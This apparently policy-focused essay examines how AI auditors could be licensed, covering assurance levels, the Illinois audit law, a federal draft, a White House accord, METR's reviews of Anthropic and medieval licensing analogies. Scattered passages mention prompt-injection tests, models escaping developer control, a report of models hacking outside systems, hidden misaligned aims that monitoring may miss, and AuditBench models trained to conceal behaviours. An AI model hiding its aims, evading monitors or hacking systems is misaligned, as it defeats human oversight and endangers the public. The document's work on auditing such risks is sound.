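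Their plan has to increase the number of auditors quickly without lowering standards. A strict accreditation test could keep out good newcomers, as the fifth year of study did in accounting. Their proposal to give legal protection to researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith might attract more people. Auditors would have to follow established good practice to be protected.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might seek accreditation or benefit from more auditing. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Not every contributor endorses every recommendation.

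Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence readers should place in an audit. An audit by a highly qualified auditor might still be graded at the lowest level if the client gave her little access.

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
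- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, so that they can rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. It is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Level 3** would leave auditors with fewer assumptions to take on trust. It is not yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

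Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses almost all requests for help with cyberattacks. At Level 1, an auditor might test the model herself but accept the company's word that customers use the same version. At Level 2, she might check the company's word against internal records and staff interviews. At Level 4, she would also have to rule out that the company had forged the records or coached the staff.

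### The accountants and the insurer

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, introduced a joint certification with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. That is a sales claim, but the joint certification does address a weakness of ISO/IEC 42001.

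One half is SOC 2, an established examination in which an accountant checks a company's controls over its information systems, such as limits on who can see customers' data. The other half is AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, which requires tests of the agent itself. When KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had an AI platform certified to AIUC-1, the platform went through more than 900 technical tests, according to KPMG (2026). Some checked for false answers, and others were prompt injections, which try to make an agent misbehave by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

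The assessors need accreditation as well. Schellman became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026. Sensiba first received provisional accreditation, then announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba 2026). Candidates have to carry out an audit under observation, so AIUC, like UKAS, judges them partly on their work.

AIUC has mixed incentives because it sells certification, auditing and insurance. If an agent it insures makes an expensive mistake, AIUC may have to pay, so it has a financial reason to want accurate tests. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, lost nothing when they reported false readings. But AIUC also earns more when more companies seek its certificate, and some might go elsewhere if the tests became too hard.

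Insurance also gives AIUC the most reason to look for the losses it covers. An insurer can manage the risk of an agent giving a customer an unauthorised refund. But a model that helped someone start an epidemic could cause far more damage than any insurer could pay for, so AIUC's possible losses would be a poor guide to how thoroughly to test for that danger.

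## Laws and pledges that demand an AI auditor, 2026

On 6 July 2026 Governor J. B. Pritzker of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law about the kind of AI disaster that no insurer could cover. It will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A month earlier, two members of Congress had proposed a federal licence for such auditors. In September six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors voluntarily.

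### The audit clause in Illinois

A "large frontier developer" must hire an auditor. This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training that adjusts the model. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. The law would not cover a rich company that reached the same abilities with less computing. A start-up with a huge model and little revenue would have to publish some basic information about the model but would not need an audit.

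Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user. The duties to have a framework and hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. A company that passes the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

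The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on frameworks, including the rule that it must comply with its own. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and may recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. But the developer writes the framework, and the auditor does not have to decide whether its promises are strict enough. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that can break into an ordinary office network unaided, while another promises to hold back only a model that can break into a power station. If both keep their promises, both could pass.

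The auditing firm must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". This includes experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The firm must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

An accounting firm that once hired two AI safety researchers for a short project might satisfy the rule on experience. The clause does not require those researchers to work on the audit, although the report must list everyone who did. A small group of expert model testers would have the technical knowledge but, unlike accountants, would not yet have generally accepted auditing standards to follow.

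No official or professional body has to approve the auditor, so in practice the developer decides whether a firm is competent. If the developer chose badly, the state's attorney general could argue in court that it had not obtained the audit the law requires. A judge would have to work out what "demonstrated competence" means, probably long after the audit was finished. From January 2027 large frontier developers must register with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of them, but the Act does not provide for a list of auditors.

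Under the Act, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the results. These rules would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year, which is what auditors in Gujarat had reason to fear. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could advise a developer on its framework and then audit that framework. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest that individual members of the audit team have, but the clause does not disqualify those members.

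The rules on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Developers have good reasons to guard against theft, but an auditor who could not keep notes would find it hard to show later how she had reached her conclusions, and nobody else could easily check her work.

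Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, though the developer may still redact it. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. However, the audit clause gives officials no clear right to an unredacted report.

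A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The Act sets no penalty for careless auditors. It does protect employees who manage safety risks if they report a violation to the state, so a company could not legally fire one of them for reporting a sham audit.

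### A federal licence on paper

The federal proposal would have filled the main gap in the Illinois law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, set it out in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June. The draft would make large frontier developers hire an "independent verification organization" with a government licence. An unlicensed group could still test AI models, but a developer could not use its work to meet the legal requirement. Audits of American public companies already work this way.

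| | Illinois Act | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| How often | Every year | Every six months |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer followed the rules and its own framework | The same, and whether its precautions were adequate |
| Who receives the report | The state and the public, with redactions | The director; the public could not obtain it by a records request |
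| Maximum penalty for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million for each violation, and each day would count separately |

The draft would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by law, and the commerce secretary would appoint its director. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would check that developers corrected problems, and how it would keep up with technological changes. Before granting the licence, the director would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts in particular dangers could advise the director, somewhat as the masters of Paris advised the chancellor after 1231.

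This procedure mainly tests an organisation's plan. A firm could submit an excellent plan and then send inexperienced staff to do the work. To guard against that, a senior member of the firm would have to sign each report and certify that the firm was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and had left out nothing material.

The auditor would also have to judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a harder question than in Illinois. The draft defines these levels as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

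One way to apply the definition is to compare a model's expected benefit with its expected loss. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to distinguish 1 per cent from 3 per cent with much confidence, so two skilled and honest auditors could easily disagree. A very profitable or useful model could also pass despite a risk of mass death that many people would find unacceptable.

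The rules on revocation are among the better parts of the draft. The director would have to revoke a licence if the auditor seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or approved models that turned out to lack adequate protection. A licence could also end if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete.

If an auditor learned that a model had new abilities and that her earlier approval was no longer valid, she would have seven days to tell the director. The developer would then have another seven days to say how it would respond, and would have to include the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was enough.

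The director could order extra audits, including some to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the draft does not require a different organisation to carry out the repeat audit, and a firm checking its own work is unlikely to report that it was careless.

Developers would still choose their auditors and, presumably, pay them. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an organisation that specialised in auditing them might earn most of its income from two or three clients. Under the draft, the director would write the rules on conflicts of interest and decide how much of this dependence to allow. Strict rules might disqualify every auditor, at least until auditors found other sources of income.

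Auditors would get legal protection in return for accepting this supervision. If a model caused a catastrophe, people could not sue the licensed organisation that had audited it unless the organisation's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. They would have to prove this with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

The argument for this immunity is that one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, so careful firms might refuse the work. But immunity also removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful. Losing its licence would become the main punishment for negligence, and that would not compensate victims. Immunity therefore makes sense only if the director is good at spotting bad audits.

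The director would have little time to learn, because the audit section would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have up to a year to arrange their first audit. At one audit every six months, each might go through only four or five before the section expired.

For those three years the draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate what happens after a model is released. The Illinois Act covers both, so the courts might have had to decide how much of the Act's audit clause the state could still enforce.

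The draft had not become law by 30 September. Congress was then at an impasse over AI, and President Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that agreement had been "elusive" and that technology had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete.

### The White House accord

The administration obtained promises instead. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The text, which he published on Truth Social, is two pages long, and signatures take up one of them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

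Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
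- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A New York Times report on the day of the signing showed why a company might need the last two. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI executives brushed aside safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can find a problem, but it works for people who may not want to hear about it. An outside auditor who reports to independent directors has a better chance of being heard.

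In Mascellino's account, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to publish it or send it to the government. Customers and neighbours of the data centre would learn only what the company chose to tell them, whereas investors can read the auditor's opinion on a public company's accounts.

Much of the wording is open to interpretation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote promises of "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor". One company might call its controls robust because they stop nine attacks out of ten, while another might aim for 999 out of 1,000. Like Desai, Patrick Sullivan, who also works for a firm that sells audits, wants rules on who may do the assessments. Their firms would gain most from rules that rewarded the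 credentials those firms already hold.

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but he announced no way of enforcing it. He also told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for anybody to get into them. Auditors do face that problem, which is a reason to care who they are. The complexity does not make a company's own assurances any more reliable.

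The signatories disagreed about how much the accord settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord states that turning its promises into law may eventually make sense.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. Duball reports that he told NPR the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. An auditor's report can support any of these, since a court or regulator needs evidence of what a company knew. But a private report to a board does not by itself make it more expensive for a company to release an unsafe model.

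### The deadlines of December

Trump suggested in September that a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord. In mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the administration's task force had adopted its charter. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force.

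On 3 December the White House published dates that the task force had agreed with the six companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding", so the dates are promises too. Stan lists them:

- **31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
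- **31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The list names no auditors and sets no date for them to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with a firm that had never examined an AI model and had not yet started work.

Another difficulty is that each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. A company might sensibly use that month to ask the auditor, as an experienced outsider, what the standards should include, but the auditor would then be judging rules she had helped to write. New York City disqualifies auditors of hiring software for similar involvement. If the companies can find two firms, they could avoid the problem by taking advice from one and hiring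 the other for the audit.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared safety standards. If they succeed, auditors at different companies could test against the same rules, and readers could compare the results. But companies that write the rules for their own auditors have an interest in rules they can pass. The old guilds at least had outsiders, such as the chancellor and the pope, who could overrule them.

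The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that keeps its promises under it will probably still need a separate audit in Illinois from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to follow federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits and are at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has already carried out a review much like the one the accord describes, without needing a licence. In October 2026 it published its assessment of part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

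METR saw material that the public did not, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version of its report. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It relied less on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

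METR could agree that catastrophe was unlikely and still think poorly of some of the protection against it, because a risk can be low for reasons other than good protection. A certificate that said only "low risk" would have left out METR's view of the protection, which was the more useful part of its judgement.

The distinction also affects how long the conclusion holds. If Anthropic trained a much more capable model and kept the same safeguards, METR's main reason for agreeing would no longer apply. An auditor under the White House accord has to say whether the controls are working, so she might reach a worse verdict than one asked only whether a disaster was likely. The companies have not said which question they will ask their auditors.

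METR could not establish that the models were free of dangerous aims. Further qualifications for its staff would not have helped, because nobody yet has a reliable test for such aims in a model that might be hiding them. An examiner of AI auditors could test whether candidates knew the limits of their methods, and a good candidate would sometimes have to answer that she could not tell whether a model had dangerous aims.

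The review also depended on access. An equally skilled reader with only the published report would probably have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring, because she would not have seen the examples that changed METR's mind. A licence or certificate would not have given her access to them. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the documents they reasonably need. The federal draft added access to staff and computer systems, and required auditors to report any serious limits a developer placed on their work. Under the White House accord, an auditor's access will depend on her contract with the developer.

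The auditor will also need time and money. Testing a frontier model can take weeks of specialists' work and a lot of computing, and an auditing firm that has agreed to a low fixed fee loses money on every extra test. The six companies' published commitments set no minimum for spending on their auditors.

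## Which parts of the medieval licence would work for AI auditors

A government that wanted to license AI auditors could borrow from the rules that popes, chancellors and masters worked out for teachers.

| Medieval rule | A version for AI auditors |
|---|---|
| Masters judged the candidate and the chancellor licensed him | Experienced auditors examine the candidate; a public body grants the licence and can revoke it |
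| The chancellor had to license every suitable applicant | The body must license everyone who passes and give reasons for a refusal |
| Nobody could charge for the licence | The body charges only what the examination costs |
| The candidate answered questions on set books | The candidate searches AI models for planted faults |
| A new master swore to obey his guild | A new auditor swears to report honestly and disclose her financial ties |
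| A new arts master taught for at least two years | A new auditor works on audits for a fixed period |
| The licence was valid throughout Christendom | Several governments accept the same licence |

### Who judges and who permits

Officials licensing AI auditors would have the chancellor's problem, since few of them could tell a good auditor from one who only seems good. Experienced auditors could, but they would be judging their future competitors. Dividing the decision between officials and auditors would let each group check the other.

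Under the Paris settlement of 1213, the masters could make the chancellor grant a licence but could not make him refuse one. That suited teaching, where shutting out a good teacher was probably worse than licensing a bad one. For AI auditors the reverse may be true, so it would be safer to license only candidates whom both the examiners and the public body approve.

A double veto also gives established auditors two chances to keep out a rival, and disinterested examiners are hard to find in such a small field. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. METR deserves credit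 for the disclosure, but an examining board drawn from the same few organisations would have the same ties. Letting candidates take the practical test anonymously would help a little.

### Suitable applicants and fees

The council of 1179 ordered officers to license every suitable applicant. A similar duty would stop a licensing body from refusing an auditor who had embarrassed a minister, or from limiting numbers to keep audit fees high. The duty would fail if nobody defined "suitable". The bishops did not define it, and Illinois has left "demonstrated competence" similarly undefined. The duty could not cover independence, since an auditor's independence varies from job to job.

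Even a fair licence would not by itself get its holder work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators the company works with. Anthropic can turn away anyone else. A newly licensed firm could be in the same position as a foreign doctor of law at Bologna, who was fully qualified but had little chance of getting a chair.

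The council also banned payment for the licence. An AI licensing body could charge applicants the cost of the examination, as New York's regents did, with little risk. Payment from the developer to the auditor is riskier. For that problem, the bishops' rule about teaching is more useful than their ban, because it gave cathedral masters a church income so that poor scholars would not have to pay.

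If developers may not pay their auditors, someone else must. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pool money in a common assessment fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The amounts are small for such companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. At $1 million each, annual audits of the six companies in the White House accord would cost $6 million a year.

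A pooled fund could still fail if the companies ran it, because they could cut its budget after a year of harsh reports. A compulsory levy, with auditors chosen by a public body, would be safer and closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them.

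### Oaths, service and recognition abroad

An oath would give the licensing body clear grounds for expelling a dishonest auditor. But it would achieve little without some risk of detection, since the Gujarat auditors already knew they were supposed to report the truth. Requiring a signature may help more. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

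The Paris masters also used oaths to enforce loyalty and doctrine. An oath for AI auditors would repeat this mistake if it required them to hold a particular belief about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may be very good at finding faults, and so may someone who wants the AI companies to close.

A promise of secrecy can also conflict with a promise of honesty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Readers learned about the redactions because METR had kept the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted evidence. An auditor's oath should protect that right. Otherwise an honest auditor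 might have to publish a conclusion without revealing how much of the evidence for it had been redacted.

The arts masters of Paris made graduates teach for two years because too few wanted to stay on. AI auditing may have a similar shortage, since developers can usually pay experts more than an audit firm can. A fixed term would keep new auditors in the work for a while before they could move to the companies they had audited. But it could deter able people who have other choices, as the required fifth year of study seems to have done in accounting.

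A licence could also set a minimum and maximum time for an auditor to work with one developer, for example one year and three years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking how well an organisation understands its own research. Outside auditors would need to stay for an extended period to learn the company's methods and internal standards, but they would also need to rotate so that new people periodically audited each team. The maximum might sometimes remove the only outsider who understood the company's systems.

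A developer that sells its models in many countries would like one audit to satisfy all of them, and a licence valid everywhere would help. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, which are working on internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. Shared methods would make a shared licence easier to agree on, but the licence would still have the weakness of the *ius ubique docendi*. If one country had an easy examination, applicants would go there, as some Bologna students went to Ferrara, and stricter countries would stop trusting the licence.

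A worldwide licence might also be worth less to auditors from poorer countries. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network. For a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any models. In the African projects, researchers who designed an evaluation but did not control its computing, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence.

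A Kenyan auditor with a worldwide licence would still need those resources. An auditor from London could be licensed to work in Nairobi but know too little Kiswahili to notice that a model's safeguards fail in that language. It would make sense for the licence to list languages as well as technical specialities.

### Known books and unknown faults

The examination is the hardest part to copy because a master explained books that his examiners had also taught, while an AI auditor looks for faults that the developer may not know about. If she misses one, her report may read exactly as if there had been nothing to find.

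Experts have not agreed on how an auditor should examine an AI system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that over 66 per cent of the audits were only concepts or proposals. Fewer than 5 per cent of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and more than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. An examiner of AI auditors therefore has much less agreed material to test than there is in American aviation, where the rules require outside auditors to complete training in a particular quality-management standard.

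The system may also change while the model stays the same. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in October that a better harness, the software around a model, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A developer could therefore make an audited product more dangerous without changing the model the auditor tested.

A master lectured alone, but auditing a frontier developer would usually take a team. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists the skills a team may need, including machine learning, cybersecurity, statistics, law and knowledge of the field where people will use the system. If the team lacks one of these skills, the audit should explain how this affects its conclusions.

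A personal licence makes the most sense for the person in charge of an audit. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including work by subcontractors. They admit that she could be a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work, which is another reason to make her sign the findings.

A master could teach with a room, a book and some students, whereas an auditor needs the developer to give her access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

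METR had much less access for its October review of Anthropic's risk report. The reviewers relied solely on the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything.

Anthropic compares the new arrangement to having examiners work inside banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The objection is sound, because a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. A licence would need to come with a legal right of access, like the one Illinois will give auditors.

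An auditor must also be willing to publish findings that the client dislikes. In May, METR (2026) published its opinion that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a negative one. METR still agreed, partly because of its own tests, that the risk in question was very low. No examination could establish whether a candidate would publish such criticism of her firm's largest client, and the best evidence that she would is that she has done so before.

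### An examination with 20 planted faults

A practical examination would at least show that a candidate can find some kinds of fault, which the AI audit certificates now on sale do not show. Suitable material is starting to appear. *AuditBench* (2026) introduced 56 language models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, some subtle and others obvious, and not to confess to them. The researchers built the set to compare auditing tools, but an examiner could ask candidates to audit similar models.

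Suppose an examiner plants 20 faults and sets a pass mark of 14. A strong candidate finds each fault with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.5, and finding one fault does not affect the chance of finding another. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of real auditors. The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of finding exactly 14 faults, exactly 15, and so on up to 20:

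P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 20

Here *p* is the chance of finding each fault, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* faults from 20.

The strong candidate passes 91 per cent of the time and the weak one 6 per cent. If 300 of 1,000 applicants are strong, about 274 strong candidates and 40 weak ones pass. About 87 per cent of those who pass are strong, compared with 30 per cent of all applicants. On these assumptions, the examination is very useful to anyone choosing an auditor.

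Real faults would not be so independent. A candidate who never thinks to question a model in another language will miss every fault that appears only in other languages. Suppose the 20 faults are really five kinds with four faults each, and a candidate finds either all or none of each kind. The strong candidate then passes 74 per cent of the time and the weak one 19 per cent. Only about 63 per cent of those who pass are strong. So an examiner should try to plant many kinds of fault, even if that means fewer of each.

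Suppose that AI changes after the examination, and new kinds of fault replace half of the old kinds. The strong candidate still finds the old kinds with probability 0.8, but finds the new kinds with probability 0.3, so her average falls to 0.55. She still holds her certificate, but her chance of passing a new examination has fallen from 91 per cent to 13 per cent, if each fault is equally likely to be old or new. With exactly ten old faults and ten new ones, it would be about 9 per cent.

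The examiner could make this calculation only after somebody had discovered the new kinds of fault, because nobody can plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. Until then, a mark based on the old kinds gives little idea whether a candidate's chance of finding a new one will be 0.3 or 0.6. Two candidates might each find 16 planted faults, one by following a good checklist and the other by noticing odd behaviour and pursuing it. They would get the same mark, although the second may be much better at finding faults that are on no checklist.

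The way an examiner plants a fault also affects the result. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. Better adversarial training made auditing harder still. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may be unlike either kind of planted fault. The *AuditBench* models are public, so candidates can practise on them, but an examiner who reused them would repeat CREST's problem with leaked material.

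*AuditBench* also reports that some tools that did well when researchers tested them separately did not help an AI agent that used them in a full investigation. People may have similar trouble, so examiners should ask a candidate to carry out a whole investigation instead of demonstrating tools one at a time.

An examiner could better test whether candidates can find unknown faults by using one that somebody had just found in a real model and not yet published, since candidates could not have studied it. But there would be few such faults, and keeping one secret for an examination might leave the model's users in danger.

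A licensing body would probably learn more from an auditor's past work than from testing her on planted faults. If a serious fault was later found in a model she had approved, the body could check whether she had overlooked evidence of it. It could also have a second auditor with the same access repeat some of her audits, a method that Brundage and colleagues suggest considering. These checks cannot guarantee that she will find the next new kind of fault, but having found several before is better evidence than a good mark on the test.

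### Objections to any licence

The case for some kind of credential begins with the usual practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, is quoted as saying in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. But a licence could make auditing worse in at least four ways.

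A licensing exam could lock in today's auditing methods, because examiners test the methods they know and candidates study for the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that standards usually take years to update, while AI changes within months. They also warn that people who have to meet a target tend to work towards it and neglect its purpose.

Licences for AI auditors should expire. If half of the important kinds of fault can change in two years, even a three-year licence is too long, let alone one for life. One year might be about right at present, with a shorter renewal test that covers only new kinds of fault. The drawback is that somebody has to write a new test every year and small firms have to spend time preparing for it. Auditors should also stay free to choose their own methods during an audit.

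Licensing could also exclude outsiders, such as a self-taught tester who finds ways around chatbots' safeguards but has no relevant degree or employer. On the model of New York's 1896 law, the state could reserve a title such as "registered AI auditor" for people who passed the examination, and let everyone else test models and publish what they found. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without accreditation work on audits in limited roles, and they propose extra training for academics who already have many of the technical skills.

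A protected title can later give its holders a monopoly, as the CPA title did for audits of public companies. If legislators made the AI title compulsory for some audits, they could require it only of the lead auditor, so that self-taught testers could still work on the team.

It is harder to prevent capture, in which the people meant to check an industry come to serve its interests. A personal licence does little to stop this, because the pressure often comes through the auditor's employer, which needs its clients' fees.

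Accreditation of organisations deals with that pressure more directly, since an accreditor can inspect a firm's accounts as well as its staff. ICAEW explains that UKAS accreditation would assess a firm's impartiality and consistency as well as its competence, though suitable standards are still scarce.

Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, a client may count as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. Even a firm that audited all six accord companies for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get nearly 17 per cent from each, which is above both limits. A specialist firm would therefore need other customers, a higher limit or money from a common fund.

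Developers or audit firms might also capture the accreditor. To reduce that risk, Brundage and colleagues want a significant part of its board to come from outside both industries. They also want several governments to have the power to appoint and remove board members. The governments may disagree about whom to appoint, but any one of them would find it harder to control the board.

The most troubling objection is that a licence could give false reassurance, because this danger grows as people come to respect the licence. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. It gives New York City's audits of hiring software as an example. The law on these audits appears to have been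 too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A licensed auditor's name might make a narrow audit even more convincing.

Legal protection for unlicensed testers would help, because they could contradict a licensed auditor who had missed something. The protection that Brundage and colleagues propose would also stop AI companies from closing the accounts of good-faith testers. The companies could offer this protection without waiting for a law, on condition that testers disclosed faults responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information.

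This is only a partial answer. An unlicensed tester can examine a public chatbot, but she cannot see how the company trained it, check whether internal monitoring works, or test a model that the company keeps for its own use. The public would still depend on the licensed auditor for these checks, so the auditor's report should state plainly what she did not examine and how much she took on trust.

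### Whether the credential could drift towards research

The doctorate became a research degree after most doctors had stopped teaching and universities had found publications easier to judge than lectures. Similar conditions could develop in AI auditing. A bank's compliance manager might want an auditor's credential to advance her career without ever auditing a model. Audit reports may be secret or heavily redacted, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, while anyone can read a paper. A licensing body comparing two applicants would therefore be tempted to count their papers.

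Research gives auditors new ways of finding faults. But a paper on a new method does not show that its author can find faults in an unfamiliar company or would report them if the client objected.

The CPA title suggests that this drift is avoidable. It is 130 years old and has not become a research credential, although many accountants who hold it never audit a public company. The likely reason is that the law reserves a particular job for CPAs, and that job ends with a signed opinion on a company's accounts. A voluntary title for AI auditors would have no such reserved job, so it would be more likely to drift.

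A licensing body could look for several warning signs each year:

- More licence holders have gone two years without working on an audit.
- Applicants can use publications instead of audits to renew their licences.
- Publications predict who gets a licence, but not who finds the most faults when a second team repeats the audits.
- Employers ask licence holders for another qualification before letting them lead an audit.

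The last sign would be the clearest. It appeared with the doctorate when German universities began to require habilitation before a doctor could lecture.
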